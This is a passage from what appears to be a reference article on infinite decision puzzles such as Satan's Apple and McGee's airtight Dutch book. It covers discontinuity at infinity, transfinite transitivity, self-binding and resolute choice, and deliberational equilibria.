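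The advisor example gives good reason to think that a group can bring about a disaster without any member making a mistake. If advisor 37 refused his piece, Eve would have slightly less apple and be no safer, so it is hard to see what he could have done better. Some evidential decision theorists would disagree if he thinks the others reason as he does, because his refusal would then be evidence that they will refuse too. In Meacham's version, Eve treats her choices as evidentially as well as causally independent, so she should take every piece under both causal and evidential decision theory.

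The step from the advisors to a single Eve is less secure. Nobody expects strangers in separate cubicles to coordinate their choices, but people often expect one person to coordinate hers over two minutes. Some philosophers hold that Eve can be irrational in her pattern of choices even if each choice is faultless. The cubicle case doesn't count against their view, because the advisors are not one agent responsible for a pattern of choices. The no-influence assumption is also much more natural for the advisors. The cubicle walls guarantee it, whereas someone who turns down a piece of apple usually expects that this will make it easier to turn down the next.

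## What the puzzles share: a drop in value at the limit

Eve's total climbs towards 1 as she takes more pieces, but taking them all gives her −9. The owner of the wine, Donald and the bank's customer face a similar drop. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in a series seems to follow from a plausible principle, and the series approaches a limit choice, but the utility of that limit choice is much lower than the limit of the utilities in the series.

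### How one profile approaches another

A profile can be written as an infinite string of digits, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Accepting only piece 1 is then 1000…, accepting only the first three is 111000…, and accepting every piece is 1111….

A series of profiles converges to a profile P if, for each offer, every profile from some point on agrees with P about that offer. The series "take the first n pieces" converges to "take all". Piece 500, for example, belongs to every profile from the 500th onwards. Each profile in the series still rejects infinitely many pieces.

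Utility is continuous if, whenever a series of profiles converges to P, their utilities converge to the utility of P. Eve's utility is not continuous, because 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on converge to 1, while "take all" is worth −9. Rubio writes the general pattern as

A₀ < A₁ < A₂ < … → A, although lim U(Aₙ) > U(A),

where "<" means "is worse than" and the arrow stands for convergence.

The pattern also fits St Peter's Offer, a puzzle from Bartha and colleagues. At the gates of heaven, St Peter gives a new arrival an infinitely long notebook. He promises her one day in heaven for each mark she makes in it, but she has to make the marks in hell.

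| Puzzle | Accepting the first n offers | Value approached | Accepting every offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverBetter Wine | (n+1)/(n+2) | 1 | 0 |
| Trumped | n | No upper bound | Hell for ever |
| The bank's roubles | 9n roubles | No upper bound | Nothing |
| St Peter's Offer | n days in heaven | No upper bound | Hell for ever |
| Satan's Apple | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 1 | −9 |

Going slowly would keep Eve in the Garden, but Rubio uses St Peter's Offer to show that it is not a general solution. In that puzzle, someone who makes marks at her leisure for ever never leaves hell.

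Choosing a lifespan also involves no best request, but the requests for one year, two years, three years and so on do not converge to any request that God allows. Eve's menu does include a limit option, which is terrible.

### Roubles and coin tosses

Arntzenius and colleagues call the bank puzzle "Rouble Trouble". After accepting n offers, the customer has burned roubles 1 to n and holds roubles n+1 to 10n. Each rouble is eventually burned, so the piles the customer holds converge, rouble by rouble, to an empty pile, even though the number of roubles in them keeps growing.

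Suppose the bank instead told him to burn the highest-numbered rouble he held. He would burn numbers 10, 20, 30 and so on, and would again have 9 roubles after one offer, 18 after two and 27 after three. At 1:00, though, he would own infinitely many, including numbers 1 to 9 and 11 to 19. His pile is the same size after each offer under either instruction, so those sizes cannot determine what he has at the end.

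The puzzle comes from a 1999 article by Barrett and Arntzenius. In their version, the agent repeatedly chooses between one dollar bill and a larger number of bills. If she takes the larger number, she must give up her lowest-numbered bill, which is destroyed. If she always takes the larger number, she ends with nothing. If she always takes the single bill, she ends with infinitely many, although this looks like the worse choice every time. Pulier and Machina each tried to dissolve the puzzle in 2000. Barrett and Arntzenius reply in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both misunderstand how the puzzle works and what supertasks are.

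Bartha and colleagues take another example from the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite. They describe a series of strategies that all have this expectation, but each gives twice the previous one's chance of winning any sufficiently large prize.

Suppose a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2ᵏ if the first head comes on toss k. Before the game, it makes an infinite series of offers, each to turn one more of the opening tosses into a guaranteed tail. A player who rejects every offer has a 1 in 512 chance of winning at least $1,024. If she accepts one offer, her chance is 1 in 256, and if she accepts nine, she is certain to win that much. Each offer she accepts in effect doubles her prize, but if she accepts them all, the coin never lands heads and she wins nothing.

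The expected value is infinite both before and after accepting one more offer, so the case for ranking acceptance higher has to rest on the improved chances. Bartha and colleagues admit that this ranking is less secure than those in their other examples, and they concentrate on the other examples.

### Transfinite transitivity

Satan's argument relies on transfinite transitivity, the principle that a converging chain of improvements cannot end in something worse than its start. Eve's preferences violate it because her chain of improvements converges to taking everything, which is worse than taking nothing.

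The limit can violate the principle without being worse than taking nothing. If the penalty for taking infinitely many pieces were only 0.3, taking everything would be worth 0.7. That is better than taking nothing or only piece 1, but worse than taking the first two pieces, which are worth 0.75. The chain that starts with those two pieces would therefore still end below its starting point. Any drop at the end of a rising chain produces a violation, because the chain eventually rises above the value of its limit.

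Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, uses the same name for a stronger principle, that the limit of a chain of improvements must be better than its start. Kowalczyk uses "transfinite acyclicity" for the weaker principle that the limit must not be worse than the start.

The two principles are equivalent for an agent like Eve, who can rank any two profiles and whose preferences are transitive. If a chain of improvements converged to something only as good as its start, that limit would be worse than the chain's second member, so the chain from there onwards would violate the weaker principle too. The principles differ only when an agent cannot compare some of the options. Kowalczyk's examples come from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different people in them. For example, an outcome might include an extra person whose life is worse the longer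 it lasts. Halving the length of that life again and again improves the outcome each time, and the outcomes converge to one in which that person never exists. Some views hold that this limit cannot be compared with the other outcomes, so they violate the stronger principle but not the weaker one.

If utility is continuous, transfinite transitivity always holds. Suppose some chain A < A₁ < A₂ < … converged back to A. The utilities would rise from U(A₁) and converge to U(A), so U(A) would be greater than U(A₁), which contradicts A < A₁.

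Bartha and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Call a number the limit of utility at a profile if the utilities of other profiles approach it as those profiles get closer to the first. If utility has a limit at every profile, then preferences violate transfinite transitivity if and only if some profile meets two conditions:

- Its own utility is below the limit there.
- However close one looks, it has neighbours whose utility is also below that limit.

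The second condition ensures that a rising chain exists. If "take all" were worth 0 and every other profile 1, utility would drop at "take all", but no chain of improvements would lead there.

The theorem applies to Rubio's simplified apple, where Eve has to leave only if she eats every piece. Other profiles near "take all" have utilities just below 1, so the limit there is 1, while "take all" itself is worth −9. The theorem does not apply to the original apple, where utility has no limit at "take all" because some nearby profiles are worth nearly 1 and others, such as "take everything except piece n" for large n, are worth nearly −9. Utility has no limit at any other profile either, because Eve can keep any finite number of her initial choices and change the rest so that she takes either finitely or infinitely many pieces.

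Discontinuity at infinity still applies to the original apple, because it requires only one rising chain with a drop at its end. Such drops occur at every profile that contains infinitely many pieces. For instance, the total value of the first n even-numbered pieces approaches 1/3 as n grows, but taking all the even-numbered pieces is worth about −9.667. No drop occurs at a profile with finitely many pieces, since any profile that agrees with it on the first n pieces is at most 1/2ⁿ better.

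### Why the puzzle needs the drop

If utility is continuous over the profiles, then some profile is best. To prove this, choose a series of profiles whose utilities approach the least upper bound or, if there is no upper bound, grow without limit. Infinitely many of these profiles contain the same choice about offer 1. Infinitely many of those also contain the same choice about offer 2, and so on. Picking one profile from each of these groups, in order, gives a series that converges to some profile P. By continuity, the utilities in this series converge to the utility of P, so they cannot grow without limit, and the utility of P must equal the least upper bound.

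Now suppose that each offer is also dominant. A best profile cannot leave out a dominant option, as with the green trousers, so P accepts every offer. A puzzle like Satan's Apple, where every offer is dominant but accepting them all is a mistake, therefore requires a discontinuity.

The proof also works if one assumes only transfinite transitivity. If no profile were best, one could choose a series whose utilities rose at every step, either towards the least upper bound or without bound. The limit of this series, P, would be at least as good as every member, because the series from that member onwards is a chain of improvements converging to P. P would therefore be best, contradicting the assumption. Satan's argument is therefore valid with transfinite transitivity as an extra premise, just as the argument about finitely many offers is valid with ordinary transitivity.

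The result does not depend on representing preferences by numbers. Alexander Doniphan Wallace proved a general version in 1945, according to Quartieri's *Existence of maximals via right traces* (2021). A menu is compact if every infinite series of options from it contains a series that converges to an option on the menu. Wallace showed that an agent with transitive preferences has an unbeaten option on every compact menu if her preferences meet one further condition: whenever a series of options converges and all of them are at least as good as some fixed option, their limit is also at least as good as that option. This condition rules out drops at the limit but allows sudden rises. For example, if Satan gave Eve a prize for taking the whole apple, her utility would jump at the limit, and she would take the whole apple.

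With finitely many offers, a series of profiles converges to P only if every profile from some point on is P. Utility is therefore continuous, so it cannot drop at the limit.

### Why larger number systems do not help

Some puzzles about infinity arise because ordinary arithmetic handles infinite values badly. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) proposes measuring utility with the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced. These include all the real numbers. They also include infinite numbers such as ω, which is larger than every whole number, and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Surreal numbers obey the usual rules of addition and multiplication.

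Suppose two bets on a fair coin both pay an infinite value for heads, but the first pays nothing for tails and the second pays 10,000. In the usual treatment, both bets have the same infinite expected value, although the second is clearly better. If the infinite payoff is instead represented by the surreal number ω, the first bet is worth 0.5ω and the second 0.5ω + 5,000.

With surreal numbers, Ms C also has a reason to wait, which she lacked under ordinary arithmetic. If escaping from Hell has value ω and each day of waiting has value −1, then waiting from day n to day n+1 adds ω/((n+1)(n+2)) − 1. This is infinite, however large n is, so she should always prefer to wait another day. The argument for waiting is now more rigorous, but never playing is still a disaster, so the drop in value at the limit remains.

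Surreal numbers make no difference to Satan's Apple, whose utilities are all ordinary numbers between −10 and 1. They keep the order of the real numbers, so −9 is still below 0, and every finite selection of pieces is better than the whole apple. Any number system that represents Eve's ranking correctly must preserve this order. The St Petersburg example does involve infinite expected values, but Chen and Rubio develop their theory only for finitely many possible states, and this example has infinitely many because the coin can first land heads on any toss.

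Standard utility theory has its own continuity axiom, which concerns lotteries. If one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good as the middle option. Chen and Rubio adopt a surreal version of this axiom. Eve satisfies the standard version. For her, taking nothing is exactly as good as an 18/19 chance of having only piece 1 and a 1/19 chance of having the whole apple and being expelled. She does violate continuity over profiles, but the standard axiom does not require it.

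### Should preferences be continuous?

Kowalczyk argues that the main arguments for ordinary transitivity also support transfinite transitivity. For instance, transitivity helps guarantee that an agent has a best option in finite problems, and transfinite transitivity does the same in an important range of infinite ones.

Transfinite transitivity is also a weaker requirement than continuity. Suppose someone cares about love and money, and prefers any gain in love to any amount of money. They prefer a life with 80 units of love and no money to a life with 100 units of money and no love, and the same is true for lives with 40 units of love, 20 units, and so on. But these lives converge to a life with neither love nor money, which is worse than the life with 100 units of money. These preferences are discontinuous, but they do not violate transfinite transitivity here, because the lives in the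 series get steadily worse.

Kowalczyk also constructs a money pump for agents whose preferences rise along a chain and drop at its limit. In Eve's case, Satan first lets her choose either the whole apple or the first n pieces, for any n. He then offers to exchange whatever she picks for something better, at a small charge. If she has chosen the first 20 pieces, she will pay up to half a millionth of a unit to have the first 21 instead, which she could have chosen for free at the start. If she has chosen the whole apple, she will pay to exchange it for piece 1 alone.

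The charges must shrink as n grows, so the pump may cost her very little. The argument also relies on the premise that an agent can always choose rationally from a compact menu. Kowalczyk supports this premise by noting that many notorious infinite problems have menus that are not compact. For example, someone who can choose any sum below $100 has no best choice, because the limit, $100, is unavailable.

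Eve's menu is compact if closeness depends on which pieces she takes, but not if it depends on what happens to her. Taking more and more pieces leaves her in the Garden with almost the whole apple. These outcomes approach having all of it in the Garden, but that outcome is not available. Taking every piece gives her the whole apple outside the Garden, which is not close to any of these outcomes. In terms of outcomes, then, she is in the same position as someone who may have any sum below $100, and the premise about compact menus does not apply.

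So one can accept transfinite transitivity for outcomes and still find nothing wrong with what Eve wants. Kowalczyk stresses that the principle's appeal depends on the notion of closeness. It is most persuasive in cases like the shortened lives, which differ from non-existence over ever smaller stretches of space and time. The drop in value in Eve's case comes from Satan's rule about infinitely many pieces, and her values could be continuous in the amount of apple she gets and the chance that she stays in the Garden.

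Making Eve's preferences continuous over profiles would also distort them badly. If "take all" is worth −9, continuity requires the value of "take the first n" to approach −9 as n grows. For some finite n, she would then have to regard eating n pieces and staying in the Garden as almost as bad as being expelled, which she has no reason to do if she cares about the Garden and the apple.

Bartha and colleagues likewise find no obvious defect in her preferences, although a money pump can exploit them. They look for a remedy in binding and in models of how she deliberates, neither of which changes her preferences.

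## Binding oneself and predicting one's own later choices

If nothing is wrong with Eve's preferences, she needs a way to control her later choices, or at least to predict them and take them into account when she decides about the piece in front of her.

### Extra options or extra willpower

Suppose that when Satan offers piece 1, he also lets Eve sign a contract that gives her the first million pieces and no others. Signing it is an example of binding, which means irrevocably fixing one's later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues observe that this puts her in much the same position as in the all-at-once version: there is no best contract, but she can easily get one worth almost 1.

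Meacham points out that the ability to bind oneself could consist in having extra options or extra willpower. A series of offers forms a tree that branches at each decision, with an outcome at the end of every path. The extra options let the agent jump from any branching point straight to the outcome she would have reached by following any complete plan from there. Eve's contract is one such jump. Meacham also allows for partial versions, which settle some later choices and leave others open. For example, Eve might rule out every piece after the tenth and still decide about the first ten as they come.

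If Eve has extra willpower instead, her options are the same as before, but she always carries out her plans. Meacham argues that extra willpower doesn't help someone who always follows standard decision theory. If Eve plans to take every piece, she does so and has to leave the Garden. If she plans to stop after a million, she has to refuse piece 1,000,001. In the no-influence case, standard decision theory requires her to take that piece, so refusing it violates the theory. The contract helps her because it removes the decision about piece 1,000,001.

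The ability to bind oneself can be hard to distinguish from the ability to predict one's own later choices. Meacham notes that when an iron-willed person settles on a plan, one could describe her as choosing an act that leads directly to the plan's outcome, which would make her will a kind of contract. Which ability she has depends on whether she will face a real choice when the time comes.

Even a contract can fail if Satan offers it again with every piece. Eve loses nothing by taking piece 1 and waiting until piece 2 to sign, because all the larger contracts will still be available then. The same is true at every later piece. If she always waits, she takes the whole apple without signing, much as the owner of the wine never opens the bottle.

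### Plans that Eve can revise

Without a contract, Eve's plan to stop after a million pieces fails in the no-influence case, because she can reconsider it and the next piece is still worth taking. Arntzenius and colleagues see her inability to bind herself as a misfortune rather than a failure of rationality. Meacham rejects a related idea, which he calls the Binding Principle, that such misfortunes don't count against a decision theory.

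The argument against her plan assumes that only what is still to come matters to her choice. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, calls this assumption separability. It requires an agent partway through a series to choose as she would if she faced the remaining options from scratch. A second Eve who arrived after the millionth piece and heard only the remaining offers would take the next piece, so separability requires the original Eve to take it too, whatever she had planned.

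McClennen rejects separability and distinguishes three ways of dealing with one's later choices, using the story of Ulysses and the Sirens:

- A myopic Ulysses plans to sail straight past the Sirens, without considering that he will change his mind when he hears them.
- A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he will change his mind and has his crew tie him to the mast.
- A resolute Ulysses decides to sail past and then does so, with no ropes.

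An agent who binds herself to a plan may have to pay someone to enforce it, and she gives up some freedom. She also cannot respond if things go wrong, as when a crew mutinies against a captain tied to the mast. A resolute agent gets the same result without these drawbacks. McClennen argues that this is a reason to be resolute, just as the losses of myopic agents are a reason to be sophisticated.

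A resolute agent, in McClennen's sense, may still change her plan when she learns something new about its outcome. McClennen grants that the case for resoluteness is weaker when an agent doubts her own ability to choose rationally, and he claims only that resoluteness is rational in some kinds of problem.

The argument applies better to Ulysses than to Eve. McClennen's resolute agent compares whole plans and rejects any plan if another would be better for both her earlier and later selves. Ulysses has a plan that passes this test, but Eve has none, because her earlier and later selves would both prefer a plan with one more piece. She therefore needs another way to choose a plan, such as Meacham's rule about being close enough to the upper bound, before she can resolutely follow one.

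In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) offers a test that does not require a best plan. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would gain from harvesting the two crops together. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has nothing to gain by returning his neighbour's help once he has received it. If both know that he therefore won't return it, the neighbour refuses to help and both do worse.

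Gauthier concludes that an agent should assess her way of deliberating as a whole, including the acts it makes possible. The farmer can sincerely promise help only if he regards keeping the promise as rational. Roughly, Gauthier's rule is that one should keep a commitment if one still expects to do better by keeping it than one would have done with no commitment. The commitment need not have been the best available. A buyer who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay, provided the object is worth $100 to the buyer.

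Eve can use the same rule. Suppose she commits to taking only the first ten pieces. When Satan offers piece 11, keeping the commitment gives her about 0.999. Without any commitment, she would have taken every piece and ended with −9. Under the rule, she should therefore refuse. A commitment to eleven pieces would have been slightly better, but that doesn't matter, just as it doesn't matter that the buyer could have offered less.

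An obvious objection is that keeping the commitment gains her nothing by the time she has to act. The same objection arises in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983). A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would have the money hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind. But if she knows she will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how she can intend to.

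Gauthier thinks the agent should drink the toxin. He argues that a million dollars would be worth a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into her mouth, and that making up her mind to drink is an easier way to get the same money. Gauthier's opponent can agree that the intention is worth having and still deny that drinking is rational. Gauthier replies that rationality, on that view, gets in the way of the agent's own aims.

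Eve's case differs because Satan does not reward intentions. Only her refusals keep her in the Garden, and no single refusal keeps her there. If breaking her plan at piece 11 would cause her to take all the rest, she has an ordinary reason to keep the plan, even under causal decision theory. In the no-influence case, she lacks that reason, and Gauthier's rule requires her to refuse a piece that she knows would leave her better off. The rule will therefore persuade only people who already doubt separability.

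She may also be unable to follow such a rule. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book, sets out the objection that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. On this view, they will choose as if from scratch when the time comes, so those who try to be resolute will end up behaving like myopic agents. This seems too strong as a general claim about people, who often keep resolutions. It is more plausible for an idealised agent whom the puzzle defines as always choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

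Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that real people need stable plans because they have limited resources and have to coordinate their activities. It is therefore rational for them to resist reconsidering their intentions, and they often do so from habit, without deliberating. An Eve with suitable habits would refuse piece 1,000,001 without asking whether it was worth taking. Bratman justifies such habits by their consequences, but he limits the theory to avoid "rule-worship", which is keeping a rule for its own sake when breaking it would clearly be better.

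Arntzenius and colleagues accept this. They count the ability to become someone who unreflectively follows a plan as a form of binding, and say that rational agents should welcome it. But unlike McClennen and Gauthier, they deny that Eve could be rational if she reconsidered, saw that the next piece would leave her better off, and refused it anyway.

Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman, in a later paper, finds resolute choice too restrictive because it can stop people from acting on a new ranking of their options. But Bratman also thinks people should sometimes keep a plan they no longer rank highest, which sophisticated choice cannot explain. Bratman's alternative is a "no-regret" theory. Regret alone, however, does not tell Eve where to stop. If she keeps to a million pieces, she may regret the crumb she refused, while taking one more and then stopping gives her nothing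 extra to regret. Only taking infinitely many would give her a serious regret, and in the no-influence case no single choice makes her do that.

### How reliable a plan has to be

Even if Eve manages to be resolute, Dreier's point implies that a tiny independent chance of lapsing on each offer is enough to ruin her.

If she has a one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each piece she means to refuse, her chance of refusing the next m pieces is (1 − 0.0000001)ᵐ. This is about 0.37 for ten million pieces and 0.000045 for a hundred million. It approaches zero as m grows, so with probability 1 she eventually lapses. Infinitely many offers remain after each lapse, so the same calculation applies again, and with probability 1 she accepts infinitely many pieces. A smaller fixed chance would only make the lapses rarer.

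A contract with the same flaw would be just as useless. Eve is safe only if her chance of lapsing shrinks fast enough from one offer to the next. If lapses are independent, she avoids ruin with probability 1 when these chances have a finite sum, and is ruined with probability 1 when the sum is infinite. If the chance starts at one in ten million and halves with each offer, the sum is one in five million, so she will probably never lapse. If the chance on the nth offer is one in ten million divided by n, it also shrinks towards zero, but the sum is infinite and she again lapses infinitely often.

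Fred, who wins his prize if he says "1" infinitely often, benefits from the same fact. Even a very weak intention is enough. If it gives him a one-in-ten-million chance of saying "1" on each occasion, independently of the others, he will win with probability 1. He could also toss a coin each time. Fred can win even if he fails to say "1" on the vast majority of occasions, whereas Eve has to refuse all but finitely many pieces.

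Such an intention would have no downside for Fred, so Arntzenius and colleagues seem right that he should form one if he can. If he forms it and still says "0" every time through extraordinary bad luck, they think none of his decisions was irrational. They acknowledge that philosophers who judge whole sequences of choices may disagree, and mention Robert Stalnaker's analysis of a similar game.

### What one choice suggests about the rest

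Eve's choices can also be correlated without influencing one another. If she is the sort of person who always takes one more piece, taking piece 1 may be evidence that she will take the rest. An evidential decision theorist counts this evidence against taking piece 1, but a causal decision theorist does not.

Philosophers disagree about what evidential decision theory tells her to do. Advisor 37 has an evidential reason to refuse his piece, which suggests that she should refuse hers too. Meacham assumes that her choices are evidentially independent, and concludes that she should take every piece. Bales replies in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* that this assumption is contrived, since on a natural reading of the story, taking one piece is strong evidence that she will take others. Bales adds that intuitions about the contrived version may be unreliable.

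Very little evidence is enough to change the verdict. Suppose Eve is deciding whether to take piece 10. Pieces 10 onwards are together worth only 1/512, so taking piece 10 can raise the amount of apple she expects to eat by at most that much. She loses 10 units if she is expelled. So if taking the piece raises her credence that she will be expelled by more than about 0.0002, refusing it is better news. The threshold is lower still for later pieces.

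Meacham's and Bales's claims are therefore compatible, because they concern different agents. Bales's reading is more realistic for a single person choosing over two minutes. But if Eve thinks she will lapse independently on every later offer, she is already certain of expulsion. Refusing piece 10 is then no longer evidence that she will avoid it, so an evidential theorist in her position would take the piece.

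Both theories allow her to use her past choices as evidence too. Bartha and colleagues illustrate this with the simplified version of the apple case, in which the offers end as soon as Eve refuses a piece, and she has to leave only if she takes them all. Her initial credence that she will take every piece is 0.01. Her initial credence that she will stop after exactly i pieces is 0.99 × 2⁻ⁱ, which is 0.495 for one piece and about 0.248 for two.

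Once she has taken n pieces, she knows that she did not stop earlier. The remaining ways of stopping had a total credence of 0.99 × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ at the start, so her credence that she will take them all is now

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾).

| Pieces taken so far | Credence that she will take them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.39 |
| 11 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.99 |

Ruin seemed very unlikely at first, but after eleven pieces she should expect it. This gives her a reason to stop, and with Meacham's utilities she should stop early. When she has two pieces, refusing the third leaves her with 0.75. If she takes it, her credence that she will take every piece is about 0.04, and her expected total is only about 0.53. The same method favoured taking the second piece, which had an expected total of about 0.64, against 0.5 for refusing. So she should take two pieces and stop.

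This conclusion undermines the credences that support it. Eve began by thinking that she might stop after three pieces, or eleven, or never. Now that she has worked out that she will stop after two, she should be certain of that, and she needs to reconsider what would happen if she took a third. If she thinks she would stop soon afterwards, the third piece is safe and she should take it.

### Deliberation that changes its own starting point

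Deliberation can give an agent new information about what she will do. Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning* describes how she can use this information to revise her credences and then calculate again. If she repeats this until nothing changes, she has reached a deliberational equilibrium. In this approach, which Brian Skyrms developed, an agent can decide only on an act that is an equilibrium.

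Bartha and colleagues apply the idea to the simplified apple. For each piece n, let qₙ be Eve's credence that she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. Her credence that she would take everything, given that she has taken the first n pieces, is then the infinite product

qₙ₊₁ × qₙ₊₂ × qₙ₊₃ × …

She uses this to work out the expected utility of taking and of refusing each piece. She raises qₙ if taking piece n is better and lowers it if refusing is better. Then she repeats the calculation with the new credences.

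The size of each change comes from replicator dynamics, a rule biologists use to model evolution. Eve multiplies her credence in an act by the act's expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility of her options, weighted by her current credences. The utilities must be positive, so one can add 11 to all of Meacham's. Suppose her credence in taking a piece is 0.5, and taking it is now worth 11.9 and refusing it 11.5. The average is 11.7, so her new credence is 0.5 × 11.9/11.7, or about 0.509.

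Bartha and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this process, each qₙ is either 0 or 1, so Eve's deliberation can settle only if she is certain, for every piece, what she would do on reaching it. They consider separately the cases where the sum of her doubts, 1 − qₙ, is infinite and where it is finite.

If the sum is infinite, the product above is zero, for the same reason that a fixed chance of lapsing makes an eventual lapse certain. However many pieces Eve has taken, she is sure that she will eventually refuse one. Taking the next piece then looks safe and gives her more apple, so she raises every qₙ that is strictly between 0 and 1. The process has settled only if every qₙ is 0 or 1.

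If the sum is finite, the product approaches 1 as n grows. Far enough along, Eve is almost certain that taking the next piece would lead to taking all the others, and the piece itself is tiny. She therefore lowers her credence in taking it, unless that credence is exactly 1, so in an equilibrium of this kind every qₙ must equal 1 from some point on. Suppose there is a last piece about which she is unsure. She raises its qₙ if she is certain that she would refuse some later piece, because taking this one is then safe, and lowers it if she is certain that she would take all the later ones, because taking this one then leads to expulsion. Either way her credence changes, so an equilibrium cannot contain such a piece.

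The theorem gives Eve very little guidance, because every list of credences containing only zeros and ones is an equilibrium. Multiplication never changes a credence of 0, and when one option has a credence of 1, the alternative has a credence of 0. In one equilibrium Eve is certain to stop after seven pieces, in another to refuse the first, and in a third to take them all. The theorem does not favour stopping after seven pieces over taking them all and being expelled.

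Some of these equilibria are also hard to defend as rational. Suppose Eve is certain that she would refuse piece 5, and that if she got past it, she would refuse piece 8. Taking piece 5 would then be safe and give her more apple. She can calculate this, but q₅, her probability of taking piece 5, stays at 0 because she can revise it only by multiplying it.

A more demanding rule would correct this. *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) describes rules that "seek the good". Such a rule raises an act's probability only if the act is better than the agent's current mixture of options, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. If Eve's rule does this even when a credence is 0, she cannot remain certain that she will refuse a piece she has reason to take.

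But then the simplified apple has no equilibrium, because no prediction Eve makes of her own choices agrees with the choices she calculates to be best. If her probabilities of refusing the pieces have an infinite sum, every piece looks safe, so she would have to be certain of taking each one, which would reduce the sum to zero. If the sum is finite, all sufficiently late pieces look dangerous, so she would have to be certain of refusing each of them, which would make the sum infinite.

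This problem would not arise if the apple had thirty pieces and she had to leave only if she took all of them. She could predict that she would refuse the thirtieth piece, so she could safely take the twenty-ninth and every piece before it. With infinitely many pieces, there is no last piece to refuse, so she cannot reason backwards in this way.

In the original version of the apple story, Eve can refuse one piece and still take others. Bales notes that Bartha and colleagues leave it unclear whether their argument covers every version. In the no-influence case, this kind of deliberation makes matters worse. Taking each piece is better whatever Eve expects to do later, so if her credence that she will take a given piece starts between 0 and 1, it keeps rising towards 1 as she deliberates.

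## Infinitely many good bets that add up to a sure loss

Eve knows exactly what she will get from each selection of apple pieces. The same kind of trap works with bets, and in those cases many philosophers have blamed the agent's credences or utilities. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published a Dutch book, which he called airtight, that works even against someone whose credences obey all the usual laws of probability.

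### The airtight Dutch book

Arntzenius and colleagues retell it with a man called Bill, whose utility is linear in dollars however rich he gets. A stranger called Ivan offers to toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and lets Bill take any of an infinite series of bets on when that will happen. Each bet is void except in the two cases listed:

| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
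| 1 | $1 if tails never comes (chance 0) | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | 0 + 1.50 = 1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if on toss 1 (1/2) | $9 if on toss 2 (1/4) | −2.00 + 2.25 = 0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 (1/4) | $21 if on toss 3 (1/8) | −2.50 + 2.625 = 0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 (1/8) | $45 if on toss 4 (1/16) | −2.75 + 2.8125 = 0.0625 |

Each bet's loss is $2 more than twice the previous loss, and its prize is $3 more than twice the previous prize. From bet 2 onwards, the expected values halve each time and sum to 0.50, which brings the total for the whole series to 2. The bets after the nth contribute 1/2ⁿ to this total, so the first n bets are worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ.

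Bill takes all the bets, and Ivan asks him for a dollar without tossing the coin. If tails first comes up on toss 1, Bill wins $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it first comes up on toss 2, he wins $9 and loses $10. Whenever tails first comes up, he loses a dollar more on the next bet than he has just won. If it never comes up, he loses $1 on bet 1.

So the expectations of the bets add up to $2, but the expectation of their sum is −$1. To see why they differ by $3, suppose Bill takes only the first ten bets. He has a 99.8% chance of losing a dollar and about one chance in a thousand of breaking even. There is also about one chance in a thousand that tails first comes on toss 10, in which case he wins $3,069 and has no eleventh bet to lose it on. This adds about $3 to his expected value. With twenty bets, he has about one chance in a million of winning over $3 million in the same way,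 which again adds about $3. If he takes every bet, there is no last one, so he can never keep such a prize.

One can also add the figures in the table by toss instead of by bet. Toss 1 contributes 1.50 from bet 1 and −2.00 from bet 2, or −0.50 in total. Toss 2 contributes 2.25 − 2.50 = −0.25, toss 3 contributes −0.125, and all the tosses together contribute −1. The order of addition makes no difference for finitely many numbers, but it can for infinitely many if their absolute values add up to infinity. That is the case here, because every figure after the first has an absolute value between 2 and 3.

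In McGee's original version, each bet has an expected value of 1, so the first n bets together have an expected value of n. Yet taking all infinitely many bets loses one unit for certain.

Bill's position is much like Eve's. Adding any of the bets to a set that has an expected value raises the set's value by that bet's own expected value, which is 1.50 for bet 1. Yet taking all the bets is worse than taking none. In the all-at-once version, Bill does well to take a large finite number of bets. Some infinite sets have no expected value. For the odd-numbered bets, the running sum goes 1.5, −1, 1.625, −1.25 and so on, and does not converge. Arntzenius and colleagues are content to leave such sets unranked.

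### A fair lottery over all the whole numbers

A second Dutch book from Arntzenius and colleagues has small stakes. God is about to pick one of infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the archangel Gabriel thinks each is equally likely. His credence that God will pick any particular planet must then be zero or infinitesimal. For every n, Satan offers Gabriel a bet on which Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n and receives $1/2ⁿ otherwise. Each bet seems almost certain to make Gabriel money, so he accepts them all.

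If God picks planet 1, Gabriel loses $2 on bet 1 and wins a total of $0.50 on the others, so he loses $1.50 overall. If God picks planet 10, he loses about $1.001. For any planet k, he loses 1 + 1/2ᵏ dollars, which is always more than $1. The first n bets alone would be worth almost exactly 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars to him, because he is practically certain that God will pick a planet with a number higher than n.

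Gabriel's credences violate countable additivity. This is the principle that if no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … can happen together, then

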